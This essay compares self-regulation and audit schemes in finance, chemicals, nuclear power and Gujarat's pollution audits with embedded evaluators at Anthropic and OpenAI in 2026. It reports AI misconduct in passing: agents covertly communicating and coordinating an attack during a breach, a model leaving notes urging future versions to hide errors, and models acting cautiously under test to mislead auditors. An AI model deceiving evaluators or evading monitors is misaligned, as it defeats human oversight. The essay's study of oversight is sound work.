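North and Weingast's figures show how much more the government could borrow. The right-hand column lists only selected loans. The interest rate did not fall steadily; a large loan in 1698 cost 8 per cent.

| Year | Government debt | Interest on long-term loans at about that time |
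|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | No long-term loans; short-term ones cost 6–30% |
| 1695 | £8.4 million | 8–14% (1694) |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720 | £54.0 million | 5% (1721) |
| 1730 | £51.4 million | 3% (1731) |

A borrower who wants much more money normally has to pay a higher interest rate. The government paid a lower one, so North and Weingast infer that lenders thought lending to it had become much safer.

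Interest rates are the weaker half of their evidence. If the Revolution had made property safer, private investors should have accepted lower returns on land after 1688. Gregory Clark's *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996) found no such change, which suggests that property was already fairly secure. Sussman and Yafeh's *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006) found that the government's rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution and moved with Dutch rates. Britain also paid interest rates no lower than those of European countries that protected property less well. According to *Financial Developments in London*, London rates had briefly fallen to Amsterdam's level of 4 per cent by 1680, and diverged from Amsterdam's only after the Revolution.

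In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, Cox (2012) answers that the amount of lending is a better test of lenders' confidence than the interest rate. Charging an untrustworthy king a higher rate gives him a stronger reason to default, so cautious lenders offer him small, short-term loans instead. England had no long-term funded debt until 1693 and £29.6 million of it by 1715. William was also fighting an expensive war and wanted far more money than his predecessors did. But the earlier Stuarts had wanted money too and had to force people to lend it, so the increase is good evidence that lenders' confidence had grown.

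Cox also argues that Parliament's audits would have been wasted effort if Parliament had not been able to punish the Crown by cutting off its money. James II had received most of his revenue for life, but Parliament granted William his customs revenue for six months, then another six, then a year. Cox estimates that the present value of the money Parliament could cut off rose from about 7 per cent of the Crown's annual income under James to about 69 per cent under William and Mary.

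William depended on Parliament for money, but in AI the evaluator usually depends on the developer for its next contract. William also had no other source of funds on that scale, while a leading AI developer can choose among many investors, most of whom have not made safety a condition. Lenders could see whether their interest had arrived, but a developer's customers cannot see whether it has skipped a safety test.

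The people who gained the power to limit the Crown were mostly wealthy, and many were its creditors. *What We Can Learn from the Early History of Sovereign Debt* (2015), which compares seven centuries of European borrowing, suggests that states got the best access to credit where lenders had privileged access to decisions and the taxpayers who repaid them had less influence. Likewise, a developer that submits to its investors' scrutiny could become very reliable to them without becoming any safer for the public.

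### Chemical companies that assessed themselves

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Even a company with a good record could do little alone about the industry's reputation, so in 1989 the industry's American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and required all of its roughly 180 member companies to join.

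Members adopted six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. The codes specified what companies should work on but not what results they should achieve. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes", which a company could arguably satisfy by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association with its chief executive's signature. No outsider had to check it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that it had never done so.

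King and Lenox set out two predictions. Sociologists who study institutions expected the programme to work even without penalties, because executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers and engineers would learn from each other at meetings. Many economists expected dirty companies to join to improve their reputations and do little else. Membership could even protect these companies by making it harder for regulators and campaigners to tell them apart from cleaner ones.

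The results supported the economists, though less strongly than later accounts often suggest. King and Lenox found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. But companies chose whether to join the association, and those that joined may have differed from the others to begin with. A second analysis dealt with that problem by following plants whose membership status changed, and it found no statistically significant effect in either direction. Few plants changed status, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

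*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, addresses the same difficulty with data on 2,735 American plants from 1988 to 2001. Between 1990 and 2000, air pollution per employee, weighted by toxicity, fell by 11.8 per cent a year among participants in Responsible Care and 2.6 per cent among the rest. To learn whether the programme had caused the difference, the two economists looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. Suppose local pressure forces a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then becomes cheaper for the company as a whole, but the pressure doesn't directly affect its plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant gets cleaner after the company joins, the programme is a more plausible cause.

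With this correction, and with adjustments for differences such as size and past pollution, members' plants did no better than comparable non-member plants. In some versions of the analysis they did 7 to 9 per cent worse, a gap larger than a typical year's improvement for the whole sample. The method could give wrong results if engineers took a cleaner process they had learned in New Jersey to Louisiana, although Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical tests for this. The plants also reported their own emissions to the government, so if membership made companies more candid, their plants would have looked dirtier. The evidence that the programme brought no general improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made things worse.

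The industry later added some of what had been missing. In its reply to the research, quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it pointed to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Neither study covers performance after those changes.

An AI company that joins an industry body, adopts its principles and grades itself is doing roughly what the chemical companies did under Responsible Care. A careless AI company would find it harder to hide among its peers than an obscure solvent maker did, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and most people who follow the subject can name them. But an ineffective programme would be harder to detect in AI. Researchers could discover that Responsible Care was failing only because federal law made plants report their emissions whether or not they belonged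 to the programme, and AI has no comparable measure collected in the same way from every developer each year.

### Nuclear operators that inspected each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every plant. They feared that another accident at any one plant could turn the public against every reactor in the country, a motive the political scientist Joseph Rees summed up in the title of his 1994 book on the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*.

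INPO sends a team of around 20 people to each plant about every two years. Some are its own staff, and others are experienced operators and engineers on loan from other power companies. Over roughly two weeks they watch crews in the control room, follow maintenance work and interview employees. They judge the plant against the industry's best practice, which is stricter than the legal minimum. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

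The public never sees INPO's grades. INPO gives its report to the company and shares the grades with other chief executives at a closed annual meeting, where an executive whose plant has done badly must face peers whose business he has put at risk. INPO defends this secrecy by arguing that employees will speak frankly to an inspector only if their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Campaigners sued the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for public access to incident reports that INPO had voluntarily given it. They lost in 1992, when a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the commission could keep voluntarily supplied material confidential if the supplier would not normally publish it.

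The grades also affect what a company pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the power companies own, covers damage to their plants and the cost of buying electricity elsewhere during a long shutdown. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums. The companies have a strong reason to want this because a careless member's losses come out of their common fund.

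INPO cannot close a plant, but the NRC can. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice passed its assessment to the NRC, which then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had complained for years about poor management, but the company had not fixed it. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a harsh assessment of its senior management, and the president and the chairman soon left. INPO had understood the problem well, but the company acted on its criticism only when it could not reopen the plant without satisfying the NRC.

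American plants ran better in the two decades after INPO's founding. They produced about 56 per cent of the electricity they could have generated at full power in 1980, and about 88 per cent in 2000. Emergency automatic shutdowns fell from around seven a year per reactor to fewer than one. It is very hard to say how much of this was INPO's doing. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that researchers have no outsiders for comparison when nearly every company in an industry joins a scheme at once. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Later, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and a few large companies bought up reactors. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that these last two changes had raised reactors' operating performance by about 10 per cent.

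INPO has missed serious problems too. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The leak had gone on for years, through repeated visits by INPO and the NRC.

INPO is the closest of the four cases to what an association of AI developers might build, and peer inspection is attractive because so few people understand the technology. But in INPO's early years, power companies mostly had regional monopolies, so an engineer from Ohio could tell a plant in Georgia everything he knew without losing his employer a customer. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would learn things very valuable to OpenAI. The American commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill found the same problem in 2011 when it considered INPO as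 a model for offshore drilling, where companies also guard their technology from each other.

The insurance link would also be hard to copy. Nuclear insurers had help from Congress, which in 1957 limited what operators could owe the public after an accident. AI developers have no such limit, and Anthropic has told investors that a catastrophe could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. AI developers also need no federal licence to operate. Without a regulator like the NRC behind it, an AI version of INPO could repeat INPO's early experience at Peach Bottom, where the company was free to ignore good inspectors.

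### A trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its most polluting factories to have a yearly audit by an outside firm, which measures their emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Until 2009 every factory chose its own auditor and paid it directly, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator's cooperation and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They drew lots to divide 473 factories into two groups. Just over half continued under the old rules. For the other 233, the researchers changed three things at once:

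- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, so that the factory could not shop around for a lenient one.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever the audit found.
- They sent engineers from independent technical institutions to repeat a random sample of the auditor's measurements at the same factory soon afterwards. These repeat measurements are known as back-checks.

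In the second year, they also paid auditors more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

The old system was close to worthless. Auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, when the true figure was 59 per cent. An implausible number of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new rules, where honesty did not lose them business. This is strong evidence that the old arrangements had corrupted the auditors.

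The factories' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, or about a fifth of the usual spread between factories. The heaviest polluters made most of the cuts. Because the researchers chose the groups by lottery, this result avoids the self-selection problem in the research on Responsible Care.

The trial does not show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced the first three together. A government that adopted only random assignment, for example, could not count on the full effect. Accuracy rose again when the bonus for accurate work began in the second year, so the bonus probably helped.

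Much also depended on the regulator. It could order a factory to close or have its water and electricity cut off, and it used these powers mainly against extreme offenders, which would explain why those were the factories that cleaned up. In a related experiment in Gujarat, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists roughly doubled the rate of government inspections at some factories. Average emissions hardly changed. The extra visits gave the regulator more information, but mostly about modest violations, which it seldom punished.

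For AI, the trial is the best evidence that it matters who pays the auditor. Of the four levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, only the two highest require someone other than the company to pay, and no developer is near them. Random assignment would be much harder to copy, because Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke, whereas few organisations can test a frontier model competently, and some of those have worked with the same developers for years. A central fund does not need many auditors. Developers could pay into it in proportion to their revenue, and someone else could choose which auditor inspects which developer.

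Back-checks would work for only some parts of an AI audit. A second team can rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model and see whether it gets a similar success rate, as long as it runs the test enough times to allow for chance. It can also check a sample of the developer's logs. A particulate reading can be compared with a legal limit, but two AI auditors could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the model was safe to release. Unlike smoke, a model could also behave more cautiously under test and mislead both auditors.

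## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host embedded evaluators, though unlike Gujarat's factories they had no legal duty to accept outside scrutiny. How much the evaluators can learn, and how much of that they can tell the public, depends on their agreements with the companies.

### The September pledges

Amodei made his promise on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, he said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered the same day. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he promised to follow Anthropic in giving outsiders more access.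 He used the phrase "employee-like access", according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A few days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

A company could keep its promise about access but break its promise about publication, for example by letting evaluators read every internal message and then forbidding them to publish anything important. It could also do the reverse, letting them publish whatever they liked after showing them little more than its customers see.

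In September, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had settled the details of how outside evaluators would work inside the company. Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator on 18 September but was still working out what evaluators would see and how they would report.

### What the evaluators asked for

Also on 18 September, more than 100 researchers signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a public letter to all frontier developers. Its five conditions can be put briefly:

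1. Evaluators should be independent. A developer should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.
2. Each developer should take in several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to speak freely to the developer's board. The developer may redact only for a few reasons, such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only through a time-limited process.
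4. Developers should not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for instance by suing them, and evaluators' funding should survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who assess the same risks, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. The only exceptions should protect data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

Some signatories work for organisations that hoped to carry out the evaluations, including METR, Transluce and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, although everyone signed in a personal capacity. Such organisations would benefit from generous terms, but they also have a reason to ask for less if they want to be invited. Many other signatories were academics with no obvious stake, such as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

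METR published its own proposals on 14 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. An engineer is less likely to admit in front of a manager that a safeguard failed, and a report that arrives six months after a model's release cannot affect the decision to release it.

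Anthropic's own list of what a good evaluator needs is similar. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company named expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Expertise included the ability to recognise when a test has failed because the model was only pretending to be well behaved. The company and its prospective evaluators therefore agreed on most of the principles, but had more trouble agreeing on the exceptions.

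### How much control developers had before

METR had worked with developers for years on terms that left the companies in charge. In a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text, a requirement that lets a company block a damaging report.

METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Each company also supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public details METR could disclose. No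 company had the right to approve the public report.

Until it approved the release of its information, any participating company could have withdrawn without the public knowing it had ever taken part. Because a company that disliked its private report had so little risk of exposure, participation was weak evidence that a company was safe.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies influenced which redactions it contested. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. A careful writer might well cut such a claim anyway, but readers cannot tell how often METR's wish to be invited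 back was the deciding reason.

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows what evaluators gain from spending longer inside a company. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because they noticed gaps in the data. OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Their investigation described how OpenAI's agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and coordinated an attack that hundreds of them eventually joined, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* The gaps may have been accidental, and the investigators praised the access they eventually received, but if they had stayed only two days, they would have had to write about the attack from incomplete records.

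OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments, though they said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged in Reuters that they worried developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted and edited the report. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have to consider whether developers would keep inviting them.

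### The negotiations over publication

Reuters' sources said both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, more than three weeks after the pledges. The companies feared that embedded staff would carry trade secrets to competitors. The two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

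If a company minder were in the room, evaluators could hardly hold private interviews. Banning evaluators from working at two developers would require more researchers, and METR has struggled to hire enough even for its existing work.

The companies' fear is reasonable, because the facts relevant to a model's danger are often the ones competitors most want to know. For instance, the amount of computing power used in a training run helps an evaluator judge how capable the next model might be, and helps a rival plan its own. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

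Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, that it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

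The two replies contradict little of what the sources said. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted the right to approve newcomers, and OpenAI's answer does not rule out control over parts of a report. The sources were anonymous, but Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. One source said talks with Anthropic had already progressed by 8 October, and a week later the company announced much better terms for METR.

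### METR's access at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal tools on a par with that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may share information with them much as they would with a colleague who works on alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. METR had reviewed several of the company's risk reports during the previous year, but with less access.

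The six may not see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture (how a model's parts fit together). Excluding customer data follows the Forum's letter, but excluding architecture goes further than the letter would allow. The architecture exclusion could matter if Anthropic adopted a design that left people unable to read the model's reasoning. METR would probably notice the change from the model's transcripts, but would find it harder to tell what had caused it or whether it was likely to get worse.

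Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. For example, if Anthropic required METR to remove a paragraph about a failure in Anthropic's monitoring, METR could tell readers that the paragraph was important and that it disagreed with the redaction, but not what had gone wrong.

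The agreement rests on a contract, so the public cannot enforce it, and no law obliges Anthropic to renew it. In these respects it differs greatly from bank supervision, the comparison Anthropic chose. Regulators place resident examiners inside the biggest banks to find dangers before they spread. Unlike METR, those examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank cannot remove them.

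Anthropic also has far fewer evaluators than a large bank has examiners, who work in teams and follow procedures established over decades. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with documents and to miss whatever they have no time to read. Anthropic has nearly 900 employees for each evaluator, although most of those employees do not train models or run safety tests.

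Six people can accomplish a lot if they choose a narrow question. The Hugging Face investigators learned a lot in six days because they examined only one event. Krell's objection applies most strongly if the METR team finds nothing, because readers then need to know how much of the company it looked at. If the team finds a serious fault, it doesn't matter much how many other documents it left unread.

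METR cannot easily send more people. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it seems to be short of qualified researchers more than money. It takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies supply access and tokens, the units in which they sell the use of a model. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Refusing the company's money removes the most obvious conflict of interest but does not address the objection about personal ties.

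### Accenture and the lower tiers

Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval before they publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The top tier adds employee-like access, and in October METR was the only organisation in it.

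The lowest tier does not meet Anthropic's own condition that evaluators should be free to publish without prior restrictions. The company defends this as a way to start a working relationship, and has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. A probation period makes sense for security, because a new partner might mishandle dangerous biological information, but it is harder to see why the company also needs to approve the partner's conclusions.

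The consulting firm Accenture was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, is to attack the models to find flaws, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic promised the evaluators access "comparable to an employee's". By October, Anthropic was saying that its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

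Accenture has a large business interest in Anthropic's success. It had earlier announced a joint business group with Anthropic, Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and joint products for industries such as banking and health care. If Faculty found a fault serious enough to delay the next Claude model, Accenture, its parent company, would have less to sell. Under the Forum's letter, this interest alone would rule Accenture out.

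Anthropic is also paying for the work. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years, far more than METR has raised. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", much as it did in the Gujarat trial. For now, the best-funded evaluator also has the closest commercial ties to the company it evaluates. Faculty may still be useful for finding faults that Anthropic wants to fix, but outsiders would have less reason to trust its reassurance than METR's.

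### A report with most of its evidence removed

METR published a report on 5 November about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the project was separate from the embedded programme and began well before it. But METR had similar access, and what happened to the report suggests how redactions might work under the new terms.

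From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, and that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgment more than it ideally should. McCandlish admitted that the company had "redacted a lot". He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would help other developers go faster and so make the danger worse.

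His argument is plausible, but it also suits a company that wants to protect its commercial secrets. In the company's favour, it let METR publish an awkward conclusion when Amodei had just asked the industry to slow down and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as saying that from her reading of the report and of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company seemed to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

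Hiding an evaluator's evidence does less harm than hiding its conclusion, provided that readers trust the evaluator. METR was able to expose an uncomfortable fact despite Anthropic's redactions, but other researchers could not check its accuracy, and METR says that its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret some of the data.

METR's access still let it improve on what Anthropic had published. Anthropic's own document on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR reached 1.9 times on Anthropic's index of test scores because it included unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated those estimates as very weak evidence, because employees had given them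 with little thought in informal polls, and because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced on 16 November that it had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "deep access" to internal models and systems. Each organisation has its own subject and terms.

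Apollo is placing six researchers inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for what Apollo calls subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. They will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. There is good reason to check, because OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training advising its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

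OpenAI is giving Apollo access to code, training data, monitoring records and some unreleased models, limited to the agreed claims and to particular models and periods. It may withhold information for reasons of security, technical feasibility or intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable. The same rule applies to redactions, which can remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo plans two reports, in which it can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

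The rules on talking to employees are stricter. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for two weeks during training. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the logs or if OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects the company from rumours and mistaken memories. It also makes Apollo most dependent on OpenAI when records are missing, which may be when an employee's account is most valuable.

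METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, so it may learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. METR can question saved versions of the model from different stages of the run, read transcripts of its work and examine the records of OpenAI's monitors. It sets its own priorities within those limits. The two organisations have also agreed in outline on a separate test of whether the monitors would notice a model that was trying to evade them, following an earlier exercise of the same kind.

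Transluce published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* on 13 November. From early December, its staff will spend six weeks studying how well OpenAI's own tests detect faults such as deception and manipulation. They will see selected tests, safety documents, many transcripts and a handful of models, with raw chains of thought. They can ask for more, and OpenAI will decide whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

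Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go directly to the committee, which will receive the full, unredacted findings.

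The public will receive less, because OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The prototype involved in the Hugging Face breach showed that this gap is serious. If Anthropic had the same rule, METR could not have published its higher estimate of the company's acceleration, which depended on unreleased models. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

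Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. Its researchers specialise in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and they will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Their results are mainly for OpenAI's staff, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the arrangement to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that OpenAI has tried to buy, and might approach again, is not an obvious choice to judge OpenAI.

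| Evaluator | Task and size | What it can see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices; six people | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | No customer data, privileged material or architecture; redactions in predefined categories |
| Faculty (Accenture) at Anthropic | Tests of models and their safeguards | Less than METR, as of October | Narrower publication rights than METR; Anthropic pays |
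| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Information for a narrow review | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion; six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI selects the interviewees; statements by staff need confirmation or independent proof |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run; a test of monitors to follow | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records | First phase covers a single run |
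| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own tests; six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | No published results on internal-only models; OpenAI approves the team |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Model internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told MPR News that the assessors had a very narrow scope and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said interviews help evaluators because employees "tell you what you're missing".

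OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under study.

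This is a fair defence of the pilot as a first step. An assessor with a precise question may learn more from the right training records than from thousands of office messages. But Altman promised employee-like access, and Transluce, which signed one of the agreements, says it does not have that access. Anthropic had also given METR much broader access a month earlier, so the lack of an industry standard cannot have stopped OpenAI from doing the same.

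Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with the US government, without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. He feared that the company was retreating from that promise, but he still welcomed the programme because OpenAI had set it up voluntarily and he thought well of its partners. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, though the details are not final. If that happens, it would look more likely that OpenAI is acting on Altman's promise, though slowly.

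### The dismissed researchers

Evaluators need employees to feel safe answering them candidly. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal the company had accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

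Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (Indian Express, 2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property.

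OpenAI rejected this account. According to The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what they described in their public letter. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

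Outsiders cannot settle the dispute on this evidence. Someone whose job includes talking to investigators can still hand over a document without authorisation, and a company can use a minor breach as an excuse to remove a critic. Korbak's fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR did not come true, since OpenAI included METR among the four assessors it announced in November.

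The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking even if OpenAI was right, because nobody outside the dispute knows what staff were allowed to say. Apollo's list of approved interviewees is one remedy, since employees on it know they have permission, but it also means the company knows exactly who has spoken to the evaluators. In its letter, the Forum asks developers not to retaliate against evaluators, but it doesn't ask them to protect the employees who help evaluators. A written rule on what staff may tell an evaluator, combined with the private interviews METR proposed, would protect both the company's secrets and the people who answer questions.

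### Other developers and the first results

Leaders of other AI companies supported the idea in September. The Forum's letter cites posts by Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as calls for embedded evaluators. Nadella also warned that a handful of organisations should not control the oversight. His warning is already somewhat relevant, because a blind spot in the methods of METR, which works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, could affect what the public learns about both companies.

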